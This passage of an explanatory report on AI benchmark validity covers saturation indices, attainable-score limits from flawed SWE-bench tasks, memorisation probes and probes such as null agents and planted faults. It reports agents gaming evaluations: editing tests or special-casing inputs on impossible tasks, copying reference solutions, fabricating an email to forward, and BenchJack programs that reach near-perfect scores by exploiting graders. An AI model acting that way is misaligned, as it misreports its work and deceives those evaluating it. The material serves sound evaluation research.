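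An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best scored 98.2%. The effective number of tasks is about 22, which gives an SE of 0.034, an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those had 0.9 or above. These counts depend heavily on the choice of m. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of tasks because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny error bars. But this treats the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as if there were only 50. The last column of the table shows the index for five of their benchmarks, recalculated with every task counted.

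| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth model (percentage points) | Published index | Index with every task counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

The benchmarks stay in the same order, and across all 60 the two versions of the index give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.92. But fewer than one in five stayed in the same band on the scale from very low to very high, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. Even the recalculated 0.14 for MATH-500 does not mean that the benchmark can separate its top models, because the usual 95% test would require an index below about 0.02.

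The index also handles scores near 1 poorly because it uses the ordinary standard error. A model with a perfect score contributes no uncertainty, and if all five models score 1.0, the formula divides zero by zero. The study adds a small constant to the denominator in such cases. The index also does not measure how close the models are to the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest value in the table although its top models score only about 79%, so the 29 benchmarks include some where scores have stagnated below the ceiling.

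Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because the same gap between models gives a lower value when there are more tasks.

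One study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference between public and private ones, and concluded that keeping a test secret does not protect it from saturation. Only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. A private test may also keep answers out of training data, even if the best models eventually tie on it. Expert-written benchmarks did resist saturation better than others of a similar age.

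Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be good news when the test is valid. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, goes further, saying that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He thinks even a benchmark that models max out on release day is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of their ability with a measurement. His colleague Tom Adamczewski had this experience with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. Models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

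That argument works only if the passes are real. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation worst on a benchmark with known validity problems, because people may wrongly believe that a question about the models' abilities is settled.

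## Compare the score with what correct work could earn

Many benchmarks contain errors, and a reader can use them to check whether a system's passes are real. Suppose the answer key to a school test says that 7 × 8 = 54. Pupils who know their tables will lose a mark on that question, so a pupil with full marks must have written 54, probably by seeing the key rather than by working it out.

If some of a benchmark's tasks reject correct work, a capable system that works honestly should fail them, so a score of 1.0 needs another explanation. Checking for such tasks requires no access to the system, but someone has to examine the tasks and their answers closely.

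### The attainable score

The attainable score is the highest score that correct work alone can earn, given the benchmark's own errors. A grader that rejects correct work at random can still give a flawless system 1.0 by luck, but an error in the answer key affects the same task in every run, so luck does not help. If F of a benchmark's N tasks reject all correct work, the attainable score is

A = 1 − F/N.

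To find F, auditors compare each task's answer or tests with the task description, preferably before they see how any system did. They count only errors that cause false fails, such as a wrong answer in the key or a test for a detail missing from the description. They leave out tests that check too little, because these cause false passes and don't lower the limit. Including them in F would make honest scores look suspicious.

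After calculating the limit, the auditors look at the individual tasks. If F of the benchmark's N tasks are flawed, only N − F are sound, so a system that passed K tasks must have passed at least K + F − N flawed ones. For example, if 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a score of 97 includes at least seven passes on questions where the correct answer fails. A score below the limit can include such passes too, but the auditors need the results for each task to find them.

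### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It had created the benchmark in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

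The auditors chose 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

| Flaw | Effect | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | Only one particular way of writing the fix can pass | 35.5% | 49 |
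| Wide tests | The fix must also do things that the description never mentioned | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | Various | 5.1% | 7 |

One narrow test covers pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The task is to make it read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A correct solution that uses a different name fails as soon as the tests start.

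Wide tests also reject correct work, because they check for more than the task describes. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function together. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. Both kinds of flaw make the benchmark harder to pass.

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which gives an attainable score of 83.6%. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors deliberately chose tasks that o3 found difficult. The 83.6% limit is approximate. Some of the 362 tasks outside the audit may also be flawed, which would lower it, but OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so an honest system might pass a few of them, which would raise it.

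The top score at the time, 80.9%, was below the limit, so a system could have reached it without passing any flawed tasks. The evidence of a problem was in the individual results, not the total. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months.

One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the setting and wrote that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2". The correct version was 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the software's later history in training, and it used that knowledge during the test.

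OpenAI then tested how much of the benchmark GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For every task, it had GPT-5 question each model over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and reference solution, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

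All three models could recall some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact change from the reference solution when given a fragment of one task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method for another task and quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

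OpenAI published an example for each model but did not say how many tasks each one remembered. The probes therefore show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. New questions that test the same skill measure that effect better. OpenAI still considered the evidence strong enough to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified results, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

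### Scores above the limit

Later scores were well above 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave 96.0% in July. The highest score, 97.0%, is also for Claude Opus 5 and appears on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, updated in September 2026. Vals AI runs its own tests, nearly all with the same simple scaffold. Sixteen models on its list score above 83.6%.

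| Score on SWE-bench Verified | Passes out of 500 | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 80.9%, the top score in February 2026 | About 404 | 0 |
| 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | About 470 | About 52 |
| 96.0%, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 480 | 62 |
| 97.0%, Claude Opus 5, Vals AI | 485 | 67 |

Even if Claude Opus 5 passed all 418 other tasks, it must have passed 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found flawed. Some of these passes could be honest. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and OpenAI accepts that a model might guess it. A thorough programmer might also notice the two extra bugs in the mathematical function and fix them without being asked. The engineers may also have misjudged some tasks.

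The formula can allow for this. If honest work passes a share q of the flawed tasks, the attainable score becomes

A = 1 − (F/N)(1 − q).

The limit on SWE-bench Verified rises to 87.7% with q = 0.25 and to 91.8% with q = 0.5. A limit of 97.0% would require q = 0.82. Good guesses and thoroughness alone seem unlikely to explain passing four in five tasks that several engineers judged nearly impossible, although a strong model probably guesses better than o3 did.

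Anthropic examined whether memorisation could explain Claude Mythos Preview's results. A Claude model compared each solution with the reference solution and estimated the probability that it was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic also checked for copied comments. It then excluded every task on which any model's solution looked memorised and scored the models on the rest. At the main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks and narrowed the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

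That is good evidence that the newer model is better, but it doesn't explain how a model can score above the attainable limit. A model that remembers only the name `get_annotation` can write the function itself, so its code may not look copied. Anthropic also found some signs of memorisation. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, but its final version contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference solution.

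The 97.0% probably reflects both great skill and some knowledge of the answers, in unknown proportions. Developers could make the proportions clearer by reporting their results on the 82 flawed tasks separately. Instead, five months after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic still described the 500 tasks as "each verified by human engineers as solvable".

The remaining failures may also reflect the tasks more than the models' abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro, second on the Vals AI list with 96.4%, passed all 45 tasks in the two most time-consuming categories, which cover work of more than an hour. Its 18 failures were all on shorter tasks. That would happen by chance nearly one time in five, so it is only weak evidence, but difficulty alone would have produced a higher failure rate on the longer tasks.

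### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro also had problems. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026 and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter checked the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks twice. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code for each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and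 withdrew its recommendation.

Many of the flaws were the same as in the older benchmark, although OpenAI now called narrow tests "overly strict" and blamed wide tests on underspecified prompts. Some task descriptions were also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

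Broken tasks with low-coverage tests don't belong in F, because these tests check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes pass, which makes a high score easier to reach. Low coverage was the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Including these tasks in F would assume that correct work fails every broken task, and would put the attainable score too low, at about 70%.

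| | AI agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other flaws | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Limit if correct work fails all tasks with other flaws | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The two reviews disagree about how many tasks are broken, but they give almost the same limit. The engineers often found several flaws in one task, so the division is approximate. A broken task is not always impossible, because an agent can sometimes work out a missing requirement from the surrounding code. OpenAI's investigators tried to separate such cases from tasks with too little information.

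The top score of 80.3% is slightly above both limits. A model could reach it honestly by passing 15% to 20% of the tasks that have other flaws, which is plausible. If the 89.9% that Morph later listed for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the same 731 tasks, reaching it honestly would require passing nearly 60% of those flawed tasks.

Models may also earn high scores on this benchmark by copying the answers, since a reference solution passes even an unfair test. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. When Cursor blocked such access in the tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from well above the estimated limit to just below it. The new score's closeness to the limit may be partly luck, but it would be expected if many of the copied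 solutions were for flawed tasks.

Neither calculation shows how many of the passes came from incomplete fixes. That requires regrading some of those passes, as the data company Datacurve did for this benchmark. Benchmark makers can also repair or remove the flawed tasks, which moves the attainable score back towards 1.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Researchers can also deliberately create impossible tasks, on which correct work would score zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

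Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. In "one-off" tasks, it changed a single expected result. For example, one problem requires a function that counts the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count for one range is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. In "conflicting" tasks, it added a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass violates the instructions.

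For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the reference solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. Based on this check, they discarded 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. Agents had full access to the tests and could submit several times, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5 passed many of the impossible tasks, but its pass rate depended heavily on the instructions and the type of task.

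| Impossible tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with a way to hand the task to a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose | 92% |

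Other models also passed often. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with strict instructions, o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Letting the models hand over the task cut o3's pass rate to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. To pass, some agents edited the tests and others wrote code that behaved differently in the tested case. Agents were more likely to pass the impossible version of a task when the original was easy.

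These rates do not show what share of ordinary SWE-bench passes is dishonest, because the standard benchmark hides its tests, and when Zhong and colleagues hid theirs, the pass rate fell almost to zero. An agent that passes an accidentally near-impossible task without seeing the tests may have remembered the original fix or found it somewhere. Remembering that fix does not help with a deliberately altered test, so a pass there usually means that the agent fitted its work to a test it could see.

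Newer models vary widely in how often they pass impossible tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured pass rates on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A benchmark maker who mixed only a few such tasks into an ordinary test could therefore miss a model that passes them occasionally. A model with a 21.7% pass rate has a 91% chance of passing at least one of ten impossible tasks, but a model with a 2.8% pass rate has only a 25% chance. With a hundred tasks, the second figure rises to 94%.

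Impossible tasks also need auditing. *ImpossibleBench* discarded altered tests that the reference solution could pass, but this check misses test files that cannot run, because the reference solution fails those too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the alterations had broken the test files for 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, and excluded those tasks. Failing such a task is not evidence that an agent is honest, because the agent could not have passed even by fitting its code to the wrong answer.

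The method also works outside programming. Anthropic gives agents office tasks that they cannot complete as requested, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The agent should tell the user, but some write a new email and forward it. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview took such shortcuts in 13.3% of these tasks with neutral instructions and in 3.8% when the instructions discouraged them. On impossible coding problems, the rates were 37.5% without a warning and 20.0% with one.

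Some passes on impossible tasks are hard to call cheating. In one case that Zhong and colleagues describe, the altered test required a Python class to be different from itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition and correctly explained why the original made no sense. This broke the rule against editing tests, but a colleague might have welcomed the correction. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether agents cheat, avoids obviously impossible graders because an agent may decide that the task is broken and try to repair it.

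The result is easier to interpret when agents have a clear way to report the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used problems from *ImpossibleBench* in experiments with 20,111 agents. Its rules banned changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent that makes the faulty test pass under those rules has broken an explicit ban when it could have reported the problem honestly.

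## Give the grader work that should fail

The most direct way to find out whether a grader passes bad work is to submit some. The tester doesn't need access to the system that earned the score, and the tests that take the least effort don't involve a language model. These tests suit graders that are programs, since a model judge needs separate checks. Which bad work to submit depends on how the program grades.

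### Graders that compare text

The simplest grader, exact matching, checks whether the answer is identical to the one in the key. Most of its errors are false fails, such as rejecting "one half" when the key has "0.5". When it passes work that should fail, the answer was a lucky guess. A system that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will score about 0.5, so the probe for exact matching is an agent that answers at random. Guessing almost never works on long answers. Zhu and colleagues judged the answers in Cybench too complex to guess, so luck does not explain Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on that benchmark.

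Partial matching checks whether the answer contains the expected text. This avoids rejecting a correct answer for its extra words, but it also accepts wrong answers that contain the text. If the expected text is "refundable", the grader accepts "your ticket is not refundable", and if it is "4", the grader accepts "14". The grader also accepts an answer that lists every possibility, so the best test is an agent that always answers that way. Testers should also try this agent on graders described as exact, because Wang and colleagues found that WebArena's "exact match" often accepts any answer that contains the expected text.

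### Graders that run code

Software tests check a submitted program only on inputs that the test writer chose, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass. Zhu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench, where the task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python charting package, handle missing data. The test removes the x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent's fix passed this test, but it stops with an error if a row lacks only its x value.

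A tester can check a set of software tests by deliberately changing the reference solution so that it breaks one requirement, then running the tests again. If they still pass, none of them covers that requirement. Programmers call this method mutation testing.

Randomised tests, or fuzz tests, generate inputs automatically. The grader runs the submitted program and a reference program on each input and compares the outputs. This no longer depends on which cases the author thought of, but it does depend on the generator. If a fault affects a share ε of the inputs that the generator produces, then m independent inputs all miss it with probability

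(1 − ε)^m.

A hundred inputs have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a thousand. More inputs will eventually catch it, unless the generator never produces the kind of input that triggers the fault.

The test generator for KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in each input but not the input's size or layout in memory, so programs that fail with other sizes or layouts could pass. In some tasks, even changing the numbers did not change the correct output. Zhu and colleagues mention the function relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, and a program that ignores its input and returns 0 will pass. A program that returns a constant is therefore a useful check on randomised tests.

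### Graders that compare final states

A state grader, like τ-bench's, compares the database or files the agent leaves behind with a target. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, describes an agent that picked the right email account and tool but entered "False" as text where the database needed the logical value false. The user received a clear report of success. Only a comparison that distinguishes text from logical values caught the mistake.

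This method is weak because some wrong work leaves the same state as correct work, as with τ-bench's impossible requests. Running a null agent, which takes no action or gives an empty answer, tests for this weakness.

The state may also omit something that the task requires. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, reports finding and fixing a check that passed an agent for joining a meeting without the passcode. You can find such gaps by submitting a near-miss, which is work that is correct except for one missing step or one wrong value.

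Some graders check only the part of the state that the task should change. Zhu and colleagues found this in WebArena and in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent could complete the task, delete something unrelated and still pass. To test for this, the tester adds an unrelated harmful change to the reference solution, which the grader should then fail.

State graders also rely on the benchmark's tools to work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 tools that change records in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. The τ²-bench tool that adds data to a phone line is described as working only on active lines, but its code does not enforce this rule. In one test, it added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and drafted an $80 bill. The researchers then built 1,120 runs around this defect. The grader rewarded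 every top-up of a suspended line, but failed the runs when they used a repaired tool.

None of τ²-bench's reference solutions triggers the defect, so rerunning them would not reveal it. A tester has to send the tool a request it should reject and then check the record.

MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with patient records, has a more basic problem. Its tool returns a success message for each change the agent requests, but no record changes, and the grader accepts the message as evidence that one did. The makers documented that the tool doesn't write anything, but the agent never sees that documentation. A pass shows only that the agent sent the right request, which may still be worth measuring.

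### The probes and their expected scores

A tester can run the same probes on almost any benchmark. The table gives the score each probe should get from a sound grader.

| Probe | Expected score | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent | 0 | An empty answer or an unchanged state counts as success |
| Random agent | 1/k on questions with k options, near 0 on open tasks | If higher, the answers are easy to guess or follow a pattern |
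| Agent that lists every possible answer | 0 | The grader looks for the right text and ignores the rest |
| Reference solution with a planted fault | 0 | No check covers the requirement that the fault breaks |
| Untouched reference solution | 1 | The key, the tests or the set-up is broken |
| Reference solution with a harmless change | 1 | The grader accepts only one way of doing the task |

The null agent is the first check to run because it takes almost no effort. Wang and colleagues recommend running it on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. Some benchmark makers now include this check from the start. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research work that uses a model judge, confirms that an empty submission scores near zero on each task and that a plausible fabrication scores clearly below real attempts.

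A random agent's score varies from run to run. On 200 questions with four options each, it should get about 50 right, and about 95% of runs will fall between 38 and 62. A score of 80 would mean something other than chance is raising it.

The results for different probes can overlap. A null agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that outputs the whole database passes 40% and 9.6%, so partial matching is responsible for only the additional 2 and 3.6 percentage points.

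If the untouched reference solution fails, the tester should first suspect the set-up. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. The solutions failed on 22 tasks and got no verdict on 10 more, and the software for another task would not build. The researchers treated these as problems with their own environment and excluded all 33 tasks instead of counting them against the benchmark. They also repeated their runs on several benchmarks, because a verdict that changes between runs is a fault. Verdicts changed on two of the 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks they examined.

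A grader that accepts everything will pass a reference solution, so testing with one can't show whether the grader is too lenient. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a faulty build left one task's grader without the correct answer to compare against. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that this grader gave credit for outputs that the repaired grader rejects. The average pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% in version 2.1.

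### The null agent in the invented example

Suppose a tester runs a null agent, which does nothing, on the 200 customer-service tasks in the invented example. It passes 46 and scores 0.23, when it should score zero. In those 46 tasks, the customer either asks for something the shop's rules forbid or only wants information. A good agent would leave the records unchanged, and the grader counts unchanged records as success.

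The developer's agent passed all 200 tasks, including the 154 where doing nothing fails, so it was not simply inactive. It also passed the tasks with forbidden requests, which an agent that approved every request would have failed. Passing both kinds of task is some evidence that the agent could tell them apart, so the 46 passes that doing nothing would also earn are not necessarily false.

However, the agent would also have passed the 46 tasks if it had crashed, given the customer false information or refused for the wrong reason. Those passes show only that it made no forbidden change. If the developer claims that the agent completes customers' requests, only the other 154 tasks are evidence, and the lower bound on the success rate falls slightly, from 0.985 to 0.981. The larger problem is that the score doesn't measure how well the agent answers questions or explains refusals, although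 those tasks make up nearly a quarter of the test.

### Near-misses and planted faults

A grader that rejects an empty answer may still accept work with a small mistake, which is closer to what a capable agent is likely to submit. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. Each task has a reference solution, which is a list of actions. They made near-misses by removing one action or changing one value slightly, and harmless variants by, for example, adding an action that only reads a record.

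| Result on τ²-bench | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected the null agent and every near-miss | 89 |
| The grader rejected the null agent but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| The reference solution itself changes nothing in the database | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the grader caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step would have had almost an even chance of passing. The grader accepted every harmless variant, so its only errors in this test were accepting work that should have failed.

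The result also depends on how subtle the faults are. Zhang and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified's tests an empty fix and, where they could make one, the reference fix with one line missing. On 138 of 140 tasks, the tests rejected these every time. But *Probe to Generate* (2026) planted faults in all 500 tasks and found that for 77% of them, at least one faulty version passed every test.

The kind of fault probably explains the difference. Deleting a line from a short fix often brings back the original bug, which the tests were written to catch. A model can write code that handles the reported bug but goes wrong elsewhere, much like the seaborn fix. In *Probe to Generate*, faults made by simple editing rules went undetected in only 10% of tasks, while faults written by a language model went undetected in 76%. Rejecting code with crude faults is therefore weak evidence that a grader is strict.

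Even crude faults can expose a weak grader, though. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes from each reference solution in DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark with hand-written checks. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks.

Some surviving faults are harmless changes that the grader correctly accepted. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues submitted 133 altered versions of correct work, and the tests accepted 44 of them. The researchers checked these 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task, so only 10 were false passes. Any figure for surviving faults, including the 77%, may be too high if nobody has removed the harmless ones.

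Altered solutions that still work are also useful for checking a grader. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening software tests, separates them from altered solutions that no longer work. Tests that reject a working version are too specific to the reference solution, while tests that accept a broken one miss a fault they should catch. Running both kinds prevents a tester from fixing a lenient grader by making it reject almost everything.

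Zhang and colleagues also test the probes by deleting one check from the grader and seeing whether any probe's verdict changes. If no verdict changes, the probes cannot detect that the check is missing.

### From planted faults to a false-pass rate

The share of planted faults that a grader accepts is a first estimate of the false-pass rate, *a*, in the earlier equations. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), an AI agent wrote tests for new coding tasks without seeing the planted faults. The first versions of these tests missed 271 of 1,307 faults (20.7%), and the agent then had to revise them. If the grader in the invented example missed the same share of real mistakes, the highest failure rate compatible with 200 straight passes would rise from 1.5% to 1.9%.

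The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes resemble the planted ones, so testers should plant faults that agents really make, such as a refund to the wrong account. Regrading real work that passed gives a better estimate but takes longer.

Planting more faults puts a tighter limit on the grader's false-pass rate. If the grader rejects all m planted faults, the rule of three puts its false-pass rate for faults of that kind below about 3/m. With ten faults, the rate could still be almost 30%, and lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60.

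*GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark of digital circuit design, requires each task's tests to reject at least 95% of the planted faults. Even people who specialise in finding weak tests can produce a false perfect result. A self-audit of the benchmark corrected one result from 60 out of 60 to 49 out of 60, and a second correction has since changed it again.

### What the checklist study found in ten benchmarks

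Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks in 2025. They chose these from 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, picking ones that had public code and together covered a range of skills and graders. They marked each benchmark on every item and ran experiments to confirm the flaws they found. Seven of the ten failed task validity, seven failed outcome validity and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. The table lists some of the measured effects.

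| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An unchanged database can count as success | A null agent passes 38% |
| τ-bench, retail | Same | A null agent passes 6% |
| KernelBench | Randomised tests vary too little | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can reach the test files | 100% possible with nothing solved |
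| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

A program that does nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, three percentage points more than a GPT-4o agent. The benchmark's makers could have discovered this by running such a program once. But of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had published a score for anything like a trivial agent, and that was a search engine.

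The 38% and the 100% are scores that a program can get without any ability, so they do not measure how much anyone's published score was inflated. The KernelBench figure does come from real attempts at the task. The researchers had a language model, o3-mini, look for faults in a sample of generated programs and write extra tests, which they checked by hand. When they ran those tests on a large collection of programs from an earlier project, the share counted as correct fell by 31 points. Another collection might give a different figure.

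Zhang and colleagues found in November 2026 that a null agent still receives full marks on 23 of τ²-bench's airline tasks. The standard airline set has 50 tasks, so this is about 46%, a higher share than on the original. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which compares the releases, reports that the March 2026 version changed some airline tasks but kept the same two checks, one of the final database and one for required text.

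Princeton University maintains a cleaned version of the original airline test that keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Its *Benchmark* page lists reasons for dropping the others, including wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and dates in the past, but does not mention tasks that a null agent can pass. A tester should therefore run a null agent on the cleaned set too.

Wang and colleagues still found weak text matching in WebArena in May 2026. The findings on KernelBench and SWE-Lancer apply to the code that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025, so a reader of a newer score should check which version produced it and whether the makers have changed the grader. Zhu and colleagues repaired one further benchmark, CVE-Bench, while its makers were still developing it.

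### Flaws that an agent could exploit

The probes so far check whether a grader accepts poor work. Wang and colleagues instead checked whether an agent could interfere with the grading or obtain the answers. Their system, BenchJack, uses an AI coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build a program that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The program must follow the benchmark's official procedure and can use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

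They applied it to ten benchmarks and reported 219 flaws in eight classes. On nine of the ten, the resulting programs achieved near-perfect scores without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed set of agent tasks, where the program scored below 90%. For each class, the last column shows how many benchmarks had it as a main flaw behind those scores. Some benchmarks had two such classes.

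| Class of flaw | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Execution of the agent's input | The grader runs text from the agent as code | 2 |
| Influence on a model judge | The agent's answer can act as an instruction to the judge | 0 |
| Weak text matching | Loose comparison accepts wrong answers | 1 |
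| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some routes to a pass skip the real check | 1 |
| Trust in the agent's output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | 0 |

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so their number is a poor guide to how serious they are. A benchmark with dozens of small flaws may be safer than one with a single flaw that affects every task.

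The total of 219 is also less certain than the scores, because a reported flaw is much easier to dispute than a program that obtains a near-perfect score. In a similar audit of Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had one AI agent report suspected flaws and a second try to refute them. Only 158 of the 723 reported flaws survived. The first agent rarely invented a flaw, but it often exaggerated the severity of one or objected to something the makers had intended.

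Testing a grader with a null agent or a planted fault would not reveal many of these flaws. SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected almost all the crude bad work that Zhang and colleagues submitted, yet BenchJack obtained a near-perfect score on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues consider passing such probes necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy grader, because the probes cover only the work that the testers thought of submitting.

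Expert reviews have the same limit. Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld or the machine-learning benchmark MLE-bench, but BenchJack later got near-perfect scores on all three. Persistence also matters, so when an audit finds nothing, it helps to ask how hard the auditors tried. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an earlier Berkeley audit reached only 73% on OSWorld in April, a month before BenchJack passed 90%.

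### Exploitable does not mean exploited

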